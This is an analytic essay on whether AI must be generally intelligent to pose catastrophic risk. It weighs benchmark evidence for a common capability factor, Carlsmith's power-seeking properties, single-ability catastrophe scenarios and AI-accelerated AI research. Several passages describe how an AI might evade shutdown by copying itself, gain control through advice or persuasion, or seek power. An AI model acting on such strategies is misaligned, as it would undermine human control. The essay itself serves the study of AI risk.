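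Carlsmith (2021) shares Bostrom's worry but accepts some of this. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, he notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them. He adds that a single human without education or help would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, replied to Davis that the gap could be far larger than any between elephants and mice. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* gives the example of a small community of AI scientists whose only advantage is that they think a million times faster than people. They could do about 115 years of intellectual work in an hour. Davis had already objected that speed only saves time, since a slower machine could eventually do the same work. But in a contest for power,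 a side that needs a century to do what its rival does in an hour loses. MIRI concedes that fast thinkers might still have to wait for slow physical work, such as building a particle accelerator.

MIRI's reply answers the doubt about the size of the gap, but it assumes that the AI has broad abilities. A chess engine that ran a million times faster would still only play chess. MIRI's example works because the imagined machines are scientists, who can use extra thinking time to solve many kinds of problem.

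A more damaging objection to the claim about generality comes from *Superintelligence 8*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book. One participant asked whether humans succeeded because of a more specific improvement in storing and communicating information, rather than general intelligence. Another noted that people 20,000 years ago had few of our modern powers, although human intelligence has changed too little since then to explain the difference. A third replied that Stone Age people had still spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never did. Both observations seem right. The early spread suggests unusually adaptable minds, while the later growth in power came mostly from accumulated culture.

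This objection is not very reassuring about AI, however. Developers train language models on an enormous written record of human culture, and a copy of a model has everything the original learned. If sharing knowledge was the decisive human ability, machines may be better at it than people.

Carlsmith considers another difference more important. Chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people can influence many aspects of how they build AI and how much power they give it. Human history therefore supports the idea that broad abilities can lead to dominance, but a single case cannot show that dominance requires breadth, or that the less capable side would lose control if it had designed the more capable one.

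### Opponents who adapt

Carlsmith argues that an AI system that sought power would be a different kind of problem from a damaged nuclear plant. Contamination from the plant can be very hard to clean up, but it does not resist the cleanup. The AI system would work against attempts to stop it, and people would change their methods in response.

Narrow systems are at a disadvantage in that sort of contest because people may be able to stop them without beating them at their specialty. AlphaGo can respond to any move on a Go board, but it models only the game. It cannot take into account that someone might switch off its computer, much less prevent it. A superhuman trading program might outperform every rival in the market and still have no response to a court order that froze its accounts.

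According to *Superintelligence 8*, Bostrom's list of abilities that could help an AI take control includes hacking, social manipulation, technological research, making money, improving its own intelligence, and strategy, meaning the ability to achieve distant goals and overcome opposition. He calls an ability a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. But he thinks some narrow skills could produce others, so a system might not need to start with the whole list.

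People might be able to stop a narrow system but fail to do so in time. One participant in the discussion of Bostrom's book feared a superhuman trader or war planner that worked within an accepted institution, such as a hedge fund or a national military. By the time anyone tried to stop it, it might have disrupted civilisation enough for the system or its owner to gain wider control. Another participant answered that people would close the stock markets and go back to signing paper on the trading floor before they let one trader dominate the markets. But closing the markets would be very costly, and someone would have to recognise the danger first. A third participant suggested that an AI able only to place buy and sell orders could still do catastrophic damage by acquiring a large share of the world's assets, and that it could use its money to hire people to do what it could not.

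These replies show that a narrow system can be hard to stop when people supply the abilities it lacks. A hedge fund's lawyers can fight the court order, and an army's soldiers can guard the computer. The argument about adaptive opponents is therefore strongest when a system has to act without such help.

Pathogens and computer viruses are another difficulty for the argument, because they can spread despite determined opposition without understanding anything. Carlsmith acknowledges that they are a closer analogy than contamination, but says that they lack the relevant kind of agency and intelligence. A virus can evolve to evade a vaccine, but it cannot read the plans of the people developing the next one. This difference affects whether people can eventually regain control more than it affects how many die before they do.

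Davis thinks that even a general system would be easier to stop than Bostrom supposes. He doubts that it could outwit eight billion people working together, and proposes putting an off switch inside the machine where the AI cannot reach it. Krakovna's account of containment suggests that this might fail, because a general system with internet access could copy itself onto thousands of computers that the switch would not affect. Isolating the system from the internet would help, but large systems usually run on computing clusters or in the cloud, and researchers would be tempted to skip precautions that slowed their work. MIRI adds that an AI would not have to be all-powerful to win, since humans have many limits and still have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees.

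### Whether abilities come together

A system that was dangerous at hacking but hopeless at everything else might do serious damage before people stopped it, so it would fit the argument about adaptive opponents poorly. Some defenders of the generality view think such a system is unlikely. They expect planning, scientific research, manipulation and deception to improve together, because all of them probably benefit when developers train larger models on more data.

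Davis criticised Bostrom for treating intelligence as a quantity that one number can measure. MIRI replied that Bostrom used one dimension only to simplify his equations, and that an AGI would probably specialise in some fields and neglect others. Bostrom himself wrote that an AI with an IQ of 6,455 might be just a bundle of special-purpose programs for solving test questions. MIRI also saw no obvious reason why machines should have anything like the common factor that psychologists find in human test scores. Researchers have since found such a factor in language models.

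#### What a common factor is

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It is 0 if they have no linear relationship and 1 if they match perfectly. Between human mental tests it averages about 0.45 to 0.50. A common factor is a single quantity that would account for these correlations. It may reflect one underlying ability, or it may arise because different tests draw on some of the same smaller skills.

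Principal component analysis is one way to measure the overlap. It puts all the tests on the same scale, then computes a weighted sum of each model's scores. It sets the weights, keeping their overall size fixed, so that these sums vary as much as possible from model to model. The sums are the first principal component, and its share of the variance is the proportion of all the differences in scores that it captures. For two tests with a positive correlation r, the share is (1 + r) ÷ 2. If the tests are unrelated, the share is 50%, the same as one test would capture alone. With a correlation of 0.8, the share is 90%.

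Factor analysis, a related method, separates what the tests share from what is specific to each, including measurement error. Principal component analysis does not, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains, so percentages from the two methods are only roughly comparable.

#### What researchers found in language models

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics. They had removed many near-duplicates from a much larger collection, but larger samples gave similar results. Scores on every pair of tests were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% in typical human studies. Models with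 more parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, tended to score higher on this factor, with a correlation of 0.54. The gains were steepest up to about 10 billion parameters. This pattern is consistent with scale improving many abilities at once.

Part of the difference from humans comes from the tests. Many had hundreds of questions, which reduces the role of chance, and none measured spatial ability. Ilić and Gignac accept that this narrow selection of tests may have inflated the general factor. But verbal tests in humans correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60 on average, so the similarity of the tests is probably not the whole explanation. The researchers avoided calling their factor artificial general intelligence, partly because high scores might reflect learned knowledge more than an ability to solve new problems.

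Krakauer studied how the overlap changed over time in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). He collected results for 39 models and 14 benchmarks. Because developers had not reported every score, only 19 models had results on all five of his core tests, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science. The first component captured 90% of the variance. If the five tests had been unrelated, it would have captured about 20%, or somewhat more by chance in so small a sample.

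Some of that 90% exists only because newer models are better at almost everything. Among children of different ages, shoe size and vocabulary rise together, although neither causes the other. To remove this effect, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each test's scores by release date and kept only how far each model fell above or below the line. The first component's share dropped to 77%. The 77% figure is better evidence that abilities are correlated, since it is based on comparing models with what one would expect for their time.

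Krakauer also divided the models into four periods and repeated the analysis with four of the tests, leaving out advanced science.

| Period | Models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

He interprets the fall from 92% to 64% as a sign that developers had begun to specialise, with some models using more computation on long chains of reasoning and others relying more on what they had learned in training. But the 64% figure comes from only four models, too few for a statistical test. With four models and four tests, the first component must capture at least a third of the variance even if the scores are random, so 64% is not clearly different from chance. The five-test version shows a smaller fall, from 92% to 77%, with only seven models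 in each period.

Older benchmarks could also produce a fall without any specialisation. Once most models score above 90% on a test, the remaining differences are small and depend more on chance, so the test's correlations with others tend to weaken. Krakauer found no statistically reliable second component in any of the samples large enough to test.

He also argues that the common factor hides trade-offs. After he removed it from the five tests, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. Much of this follows from the arithmetic. The five tests have almost equal weights in the first component, so what is left of each model's five standardised scores must add up to nearly zero, and a model above zero on some tests must be below it on others. If these remainders vary equally, their average correlation is −0.25 for any set of models. The pattern does suggest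 that competition mathematics and advanced science form one group, and school arithmetic and programming another, but it does not show that getting better at one group makes a model worse at the other.

Newer and larger samples support the common factor more firmly than they support its decline. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) analyzed a July 2026 leaderboard of 96 model configurations, each a model at a particular effort setting, on 12 benchmarks, including four economic ones meant to represent paid professional work or tasks with many steps. The first principal component accounted for 79% of the variance. Removing the effect of release date lowered the first factor's share of the common variance from 74.5%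 to 59.6%, but the uncertainty range included no drop.

Zhu also tested whether economic benchmark scores could be predicted from other benchmark scores. A configuration's average on the other 11 benchmarks predicted 77% of the variation in its score on an economic benchmark left out of the analysis. Using three factors instead of one average raised this to 81%, although the advantage disappeared with some prediction methods. A single score misses some specialisation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) cites an analysis that found a second component, which distinguished models that were strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics, a profile common among Claude models.

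#### What the results say about danger

All these samples contain only language models, which developers built with similar methods and overlapping training text, usually to be useful for many purposes. None includes Stockfish or AlphaFold, neither of which could attempt a question about history or law. The common factor therefore provides no evidence about whether a specialised system can be extremely good in a dangerous field and incapable in every other. Stockfish and AlphaFold show that systems can be this specialised in harmless fields.

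Even for language models, a strong common factor is compatible with a profile as uneven as GPT-5's, because correlations depend on how models' scores differ from one another, not on how high the scores are. If every model gained 40 points in mathematics and nothing in memory, no correlation would change. The benchmarks also include little or nothing that directly measures deception, persuasion or strategy against an opponent.

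The evidence does support the narrower conclusion that if one language model is better than another at programming, it is probably better at science and office work too. A developer that finds a dangerous ability in a new language model should therefore expect it to have improved in other fields as well. But the evidence gives no reason to dismiss the risk from a specialised system because it lacks those other abilities.

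### Carlsmith's three properties

Carlsmith avoids many of these problems by specifying what a system would need in order to take power, without requiring it to be an AGI. He names three properties:

- **Advanced capability.** The system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that confer significant power when done at an advanced level. His examples include scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy.
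- **Agentic planning.** It makes plans and carries them out in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- **Strategic awareness.** Its model of the world is good enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the environment.

AlphaGo plans ahead, but it lacks strategic awareness, and skill at Go confers little power. Writing an excellent business plan on request is not enough for a language model to meet the second condition, which requires a system to choose its actions to promote its own objectives. A thermostat does not plan. Carlsmith counts a system as planning if its behaviour is close enough to planning for people to predict it on that basis, even if the system is not conscious of its plans and does not reason exactly as a person does.

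Because the first condition includes the word "some", a system that was superhuman only at hacking and persuasion could meet it. A collection of smaller systems working together could also meet it. Carlsmith deliberately sets this threshold lower than "human-level AI" or superintelligence, and accepts that it may include systems that are not very threatening. He says he has yet to hear of a good capability threshold that is both necessary and sufficient for danger.

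Strategic awareness does require some breadth. Carlsmith's test is whether the system could answer questions about as well as humans can, such as what would happen if it had more computing power or if it tried to stop people from turning it off. Answering them takes knowledge of computers, institutions and human behaviour. His version therefore requires broad understanding but not broad skill, which fits the argument about adaptive opponents better. A system facing resistance must understand how people might resist, but it may not need to write good poetry or fold laundry.

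Developers might not build many systems of this kind. Carlsmith notes that tasks such as translation and protein classification do not seem to require planning or strategic awareness, and that specialised systems may be more efficient. But planning is useful for many of the jobs people want AI to do, and training a system for complex work might produce it even if nobody intended it. The researcher Eric Drexler argues that developers can and should build advanced AI without goals of this sort.

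A system with the three properties would not necessarily seek power, but Carlsmith argues that one with badly chosen objectives may have reason to, because power helps with a wide range of objectives. This would end in catastrophe only if developers also had strong incentives to build such systems, found it much harder to make safe ones than ones that merely look attractive to deploy, and failed to correct the problem before people permanently lost power. In 2021 he put the chance of all this happening by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later at more than 10%. He describes these estimates as subjective and unstable.

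The philosophers Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, also deny that the argument needs a single, unified general intelligence. They suggest the word "supercapability" for great skill at the various tasks that help a system gain power. They add that AI systems might gain power through sheer numbers, since software is easy to copy, or because people hand it to them, as when a military gives AI control of its drones. In either case, each system could be less capable than Bostrom's superintelligence.

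Bales and colleagues also discuss an objection from Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, who argue that AI would threaten humanity only if it had a rich form of general intelligence, including the ability to reflect on its own goals and change them. They argue that such a system would seek rational and ethical coherence, so it might abandon a goal that led to catastrophe. Bales and colleagues reply that many people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without examining their goals in this way, which makes it hard to rely on general intelligence to prevent machines from doing the same.

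### The harms this case covers

The argument that generality makes AI dangerous is mainly about loss of control. Carlsmith limits his argument to AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended, and Bales and colleagues set aside human error and malicious misuse. Krakovna mentions bad actors, but mostly as people who might push AI development too far.

The arguments that an AI needs broad abilities to be dangerous are much weaker for misuse, where a human attacker can adapt when the police change their methods, and for accidents, where there is no opponent. They therefore don't support the claim that AI must be general to be dangerous, unless "dangerous" means able to take or keep power without willing human help.

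## The case that one superhuman ability can be enough

Some people think an AI system could cause a catastrophe with a single ability, provided that people, money or other machines supplied whatever else was needed. Transformer, which compares such a system to a toddler with a gun, expects the first risks to whole societies to come from AI that is superhuman in one dangerous field and mediocre in every other. The argument for this view has four premises:

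1. At least one ability, at a high enough level, could cause a catastrophe if everything else the project needed were in place.
2. An AI system could reach that level without matching people in most other fields.
3. The system, or whoever used it, could get everything else from outside.
4. Nobody would stop the project in time.

If all four are true, a system that is not generally intelligent could pose a catastrophic risk.

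One superhuman ability is enough to support the conclusion, as long as it satisfies every premise. Stockfish's skill at chess satisfies the second premise, but nobody can cause a catastrophe by playing chess.

### Abilities powerful enough for a catastrophe

Bostrom sets a very high standard for the "superpowers" on his list, such as hacking and social manipulation, because he is asking how an AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning one large enough for complete world domination.

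Kaj Sotala considers a decisive strategic advantage, which would let an AI dominate the world, too high a standard for judging danger. An AI could cause a catastrophe without ever dominating the world, for example by launching an attack that killed most of humanity and destroyed the AI as well. Sotala therefore defines a major strategic advantage as one large enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. He defines a catastrophe as serious damage to human well-being on a global scale, with ten million or more deaths.

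He uses the term "crucial capability" for an ability that, at a high enough level, could by itself allow catastrophic damage or a seizure of power. His three main examples are social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. He thinks crucial capabilities could emerge anywhere on the path from narrow AI to superintelligence. An AI would then have to be superhuman only in the dimensions that let it do harm, which is his answer to critics who dismiss worries about superintelligence because intelligence has many dimensions.

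How skilled a system must be to cause a catastrophe depends on the rest of the world. Skill at designing pathogens that would be catastrophic in a country with no vaccine industry might be manageable in one that could produce a new vaccine within weeks. Sotala also points out that human-level intelligence is enough for someone who controls a nuclear arsenal to start a world war. In that case the damage comes mostly from the person's position, so the words "by itself" in the definition are too strong. Every crucial capability works through something else, such as a weapon, a laboratory or a network, which is why the argument depends so heavily on the third premise.

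Lowering the standard from domination to catastrophe also affects when an AI might turn against people. An AI certain of eventual victory would have reason to wait. But if several AIs were competing, each would risk another moving first, and one of them might act even with a slim chance of winning. It could kill hundreds of millions of people even if it lost. This part of Sotala's case requires an AI that has goals and understands its rivals, so it does not apply to a tool like AlphaFold.

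Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, use a different threshold. They call an AI technology prepotent if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and if no group of people could stop or reverse the change, even if they all agreed to try.

A prepotent AI would not necessarily kill anyone, but Critch and Krueger expect that it probably would unless its developers took great care. Their reason is that people can survive only within a narrow range of temperatures, air pressures and atmospheres, while machines can run on Mars or under the ocean. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, by jbkjr, quotes an interview in which Critch compared this to losing control of a set of knobs, any of which might end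 up in the wrong position.

Critch and Krueger deliberately avoid starting from superintelligence, because an AI would not need all the abilities of a superintelligence to threaten human survival. They name three abilities that might each be enough: "technological autonomy", replication speed and "social acumen". Technological autonomy is hardly narrow, since it means outperforming the combined efforts of the world's top scientists, engineers and industry professionals.

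Replication is their best example of a narrow ability with enormous effects. A virus can kill a vastly more intelligent animal because it has to solve only one specialised problem, getting past the immune system. The comparison works less well for AI that copies itself. A virus uses machinery already inside the host's cells, whereas an AI that consumed the Earth's resources would have to build or seize mines, power stations and factories. The analogy better supports the fear of an AI that helps somebody design a virus.

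### Whether the dangerous ability could come first

Hendrycks and colleagues include two that are dangerous almost by definition among the types of AI they think could arrive before AGI. "Pandemic AI" could engineer and produce new, infectious and virulent pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. "Cyberwarfare AI" could design and carry out sophisticated, multi-stage campaigns against critical infrastructure such as power grids, financial systems and defence networks.

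Either type could exist before AGI as they define it, because their test for AGI includes abilities that neither type needs. An AI could break into a power grid, for example, without being able to repeat a rhythm or recognise a shape after rotation, which are both part of the test.

But both definitions require more than one skill. Designing a pathogen is a problem in biology, while producing one takes laboratory work, or control over people or machines that can do it. Carrying out a campaign in stages takes planning and adapting when a defender reacts. A system that met either definition would be much broader than AlphaFold, though still much narrower than a person.

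The second premise is therefore well supported if "narrow" means only "short of AGI", but less certain if it means a tool with one function, because such a tool would meet neither definition without people's help. The common factor in language models' test scores doesn't count against the first reading, because a model that beats other models at most things can still be worse than people at many of them.

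### Getting the missing parts from elsewhere

#### People supply them

Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking requires the AI itself to plan and to understand power, but a person using an AI can do both. An intelligence agency might have a system that is superb at breaking into computers but has no aims of its own. The agency's staff would choose the targets, decide when to act and when to lie low, and respond when the other side improved its defences. They would also hide the operation and protect it from interference. Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, also had no aims of its own, and its makers supplied years of planning and detailed intelligence.

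The agency and its AI together have general intelligence, so generality is still what makes them dangerous. That is little comfort, because the world already has billions of generally intelligent people. Most of them don't want to cause a catastrophe, and the few who do usually can't because they lack some rare skill. An AI that supplies that skill increases the number of people who could succeed, even if it can do nothing else.

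Prevention is easier when people do the planning. They have to communicate, buy things and recruit help, which gives the police a chance to detect them, and a company can cut off their access to the AI. One person can also direct only so many systems at once, a limit that software directing itself would not have.

#### The ability buys them

A system can also use its one skill to get things it could not produce itself. A very profitable trading system could pay for lawyers, engineers and computing power, and a persuasive system might get passwords or permissions from people.

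In one of Sotala's scenarios, an AI advises Google on strategy. The AI has no official power, but Google grows more influential by following its advice and accepts increasingly questionable suggestions until society can no longer stop the company. Sotala notes that an adviser could gain control in practice if its advice had never been wrong and nobody wanted to risk their job by rejecting it. People might also free an AI deliberately because they faced competitive pressure, had criminal or ideological motives, trusted the AI, or were dying and had nothing to lose.

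These exchanges have limits. The seller of a dangerous material may refuse the money or call the police. A model that predicts protein structures has nothing to trade until someone turns its predictions into a product. And an AI that could guide a large company for years would have to understand markets, competitors, the law and its own employer, so it wouldn't really be narrow.

Critch and Krueger use the Holocaust as an example of how powerful social acumen can be. One man's speeches and writings did a great deal to bring it about at a time of political unrest, but they had that effect because a party, a bureaucracy and an army acted on them. An AI with the same skill would also need followers, though it could talk to millions of people individually.

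#### Other systems supply them

Eric Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* describes how many limited systems might together do what people expect of a superintelligence. Drexler pictured a growing collection of AI services instead of a single agent with its own long-term goals. One service might translate documents, another design circuits and a third check the designs, each with a bounded task and limited resources. Some services would develop new ones, so the collection could expand into new fields. Drexler presented this as a way to get the benefits of very advanced AI without building a powerful independent agent. It also means a group of systems could have general abilities even if none of its members did.

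Developers have since trained single language models that can translate, write code and check their own work, jobs that Drexler thought could go to separately developed systems. Sotala's *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* gave an economic reason to expect something like this. Adapting a narrow system to a new task often requires major changes or a complete redesign, so a system that can learn many tasks makes it much cheaper to replace human workers. As machines take over the routine jobs, the remaining ones increasingly require the flexibility that narrow systems lack.

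Drexler's picture fits the way people use these models better than the way developers train them. A general-purpose model can send a chess position to Stockfish or a protein sequence to AlphaFold, and several copies of one model can work on different parts of a job. But somebody or something has to divide the work, pass the results along and notice when a result is wrong. If a general-purpose model does this, the combination contains a general system, and if people do it, the danger comes from people and narrow tools working together.

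AI systems could cause harm together without anything coordinating them. Critch and Krueger define an AI system as any collection of automated decision-making units, whether or not they cooperate, and warn that many systems could cause a catastrophe through their combined effects. jbkjr explains Critch's point with the example of pollution, where each driver gets to work on time but their cars pollute the air everyone breathes. Similarly, many AI systems could each do what their owners wanted while together making the world less habitable. This danger would come from narrow systems, but none of them would need to be superhuman.

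### The problem of bottlenecks

The main objection to the argument is that an attacker who gets superhuman help with one step may fail at the next. Simple arithmetic shows when the objection holds.

Suppose a project has five stages and succeeds only if every stage does. The stages and their chances of success are invented for illustration. Each figure is the chance of completing that stage once the earlier ones have succeeded, so the project's chance of success is the product of all five.

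| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Stage 5 | Whole project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hard stage, no AI | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.6% |
| One hard stage, AI helps with stage 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 47% |
| Two hard stages, no AI | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.16% |
| Two hard stages, AI helps with stage 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 2.9% |
| Two hard stages, AI helps with both | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 52% |

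If only one stage is hard, a narrow AI turns a project that would almost certainly fail into one that succeeds nearly half the time, but if two are hard, the project is still very likely to fail with the same AI. Even if the AI made success at stage 3 certain, the project's chance of success would be only 3.2%, the product of the chances at the other four stages.

To judge how dangerous an ability is, an evaluator has to measure the ability and also know which other stages of causing harm are hard. An AI that can design weapons is extremely dangerous if design is the only real obstacle, but much less so if building and delivering the weapon are just as hard, until something helps with those stages too.

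Hendrycks and colleagues compare an artificial mind to an engine held back by its weakest part. This comparison works for a machine that must do everything by itself, but it is misleading for a machine with human partners, because a partner can do the tasks the machine is bad at if they are good at them.

The last row of the table supports the view that the danger of AI comes from its generality. A system that could help with both hard stages would raise the chance of success to 52%, about 18 times the chance with the narrow system. So even if one superhuman ability can be enough, a second may add far more danger than the first.

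Defenders of the argument can reply that a 2.9% chance is not small when the harm would be catastrophic. In both versions of the project, help with stage 3 multiplies the chance of success by 18. If success would kill ten million people, the expected number of deaths in the version with two hard stages rises from about 16,000 to about 290,000.

They can also point out that more than one group may try. If ten groups made independent attempts at the project with two hard stages, the chance of at least one success would rise from 1.6% to 26%. Real attempts would not be fully independent, since all ten groups might fail for the same technical reason, or the first failure might alert the police to the rest. But software is easy to copy, so an AI that helps one group can help many.

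A third reply is that the attackers may be able to choose a different project. Although each added step makes a plan less likely to succeed, having alternative plans raises the chance that at least one works. Sotala therefore argues that blocking a single path to disaster is not enough. This reply is weaker for a narrow system than for a broad one, because an ability useful in only one kind of plan offers few alternatives.

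The same arithmetic helps people who want to stop the project, which bears on the fourth premise. In the version where AI has raised the total to 47%, defenders can bring it back down to 2.9% without changing the AI if they cut the chance of success at the last stage from 0.8 to 0.05. They may be able to do this by screening purchases, repairing software or keeping vaccines ready, and AI can help them too. Whether they do it in time depends on how quickly the harm spreads and whether anyone has noticed which stage has become easy. The truth of the fourth premise therefore depends on how well societies prepare, and it can change from one year to the next for the same ability.

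### AI research as the ability that produces others

Most of the abilities on Bostrom's list would leave an AI dependent on someone else for the rest, but the ability to improve AI might not. A system that was good only at AI research could design a second system that was good at hacking, persuasion or biology, and so supply the missing abilities one after another. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "Recursive AI" for a system that can carry out all of AI research and development without human input, producing markedly more advanced AI systems.

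Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* describes how Tom Davidson, of the nonprofit Forethought Research, thinks AI could speed up its own development. He estimates that fewer than 100 top researchers may be responsible for the biggest innovations in AI. A company with an AI that could do research as well as they do could run thousands or millions of copies, and each generation could then design a better one. Estimates based on interviews with AI researchers suggest that progress could speed up by a factor of 2 to 20, and Davidson considers even larger increases possible.

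#### How much AI speeds up AI research now

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks reviewing data on released and unreleased models at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimates that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

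The estimate is very uncertain. METR thinks the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that different ways of analysing the benchmarks give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. Readers cannot check most of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it did this to avoid revealing information that could speed up other developers.

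Even if the factor of two is right, people still direct the work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that most of the acceleration comes from people using models as research assistants, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

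Anthropic therefore does not have a Recursive AI, but a company could see large effects long before it had one. In an earlier review, METR (2026) criticised an Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

#### Bottlenecks inside research

Anthropic employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. These estimates came from informal polls, and METR treats them as very weak evidence. METR also points out that making individuals more productive does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

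Thomas Kwa of METR has written about one reason for the difference, in an analysis with which some of his colleagues disagree. Suppose that AI speeds up coding but not the other work in a research project, and that extra code cannot replace the other work. Then:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ [(1 − f) + f ÷ s]

Here f is the share of time that coding used to take and s is how many times faster it has become. If coding took half the time and is now 12 times faster, the project as a whole goes about 1.8 times faster. If coding took no time at all, the speed-up would still be only 2. (The example is illustrative, and the employees' figure covered all their work.)

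The data in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* suggest that AI research requires several abilities, which a system can have to different degrees. Between March and October, the estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents working alone rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. But in one breakdown by type of task, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users. A company that automated only the monitoring would soon be held up by the work of writing that code.

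Research judgement seems to be another bottleneck. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test on questions whose answers are hard to check. Researchers gave agents the main questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars to spend on models and computing. The papers' original authors reviewed the agents' two attempts and rejected both. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly dropped them based on poor or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and left more than half of their AI model budget unspent. When their own automated reviews found problems, the agents mostly added caveats.

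Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the attempts and may have preferred their own approach. Still, other evaluations have found that agents can make progress on research tasks whose results are easy to check, so their weakness seems to be deciding what to try and when to change course. METR's factor of two also comes from well-specified tasks, so it may overstate how quickly AI is improving at other tasks.

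#### Whether the process could sustain itself

Research that speeds up further research does not necessarily lead to an intelligence explosion. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, calculates that this feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger than current data suggest just to sustain itself. In a simplified example, if every improvement in AI led to another one a fifth as large, the total improvement would be only 1.25 times the first. If each led to one at least as large, the improvements would continue indefinitely. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he may be doing the same.

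METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this finding because its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment. The finding is also consistent with Naam's, since progress can continue, and even speed up, without the loop being strong enough to cause runaway progress.

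All the agents in these studies are general-purpose models. They can write code, read papers and plan experiments because their developers trained them on a wide range of material. The results are therefore evidence that AI can help produce more capable AI, but not that a narrow system could. Judging which experiment is worth running may take broad understanding that a specialised system would lack. If a research system created an AI with every ability on Bostrom's list, the most dangerous system would then be a general one, even though a single ability had started the process.

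## The case that no level of capability settles the risk

Both views described so far base the danger on what a system can do, whether a catastrophe takes many abilities or only one. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think this is a mistake. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. By "normal" they mean that the effects of AI will take decades to arrive, as people find uses for it and reorganise their work around it, and that people can keep control of it as a tool. They don't mean that the effects will be minor, since electricity and the internet both transformed society. This is their median forecast, and they admit that they can't be certain of it.

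### Why AGI would not be a milestone

A month later, in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor contrasted AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project had an unmistakable goal, because a bomb either explodes or it doesn't. Reaching that goal had immediate effects, since the bomb helped end the Second World War quickly and reshaped relations between states. By contrast, they expect no single level of AI ability to stand out from the levels just above and below it, and little to change on the day a company reaches AGI.

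The delay comes from the changes that have to follow an invention. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the text of a talk that Narayanan gave in July, describes how factory owners first tried to put electric generators where their steam boilers had been. This didn't work, and it took 40 years to develop factories that exploited the new technology, with power wherever it was needed, a layout built around the assembly line, and different ways of hiring and training workers. Companies that adopt AI must likewise build products, retrain staff and reorganise, and they often have to wait for laws to change.

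This is also why Narayanan and Kapoor think people could identify AGI only in retrospect. People care about AGI because of its expected effects, and nobody knows on the day a system is released whether it will transform anything. A definition that a laboratory can test has to describe the system itself, and a system's properties are only loosely linked to its effects. For example, however capable an AI is, it can't do a medical researcher's whole job if society won't let it run large experiments on people.

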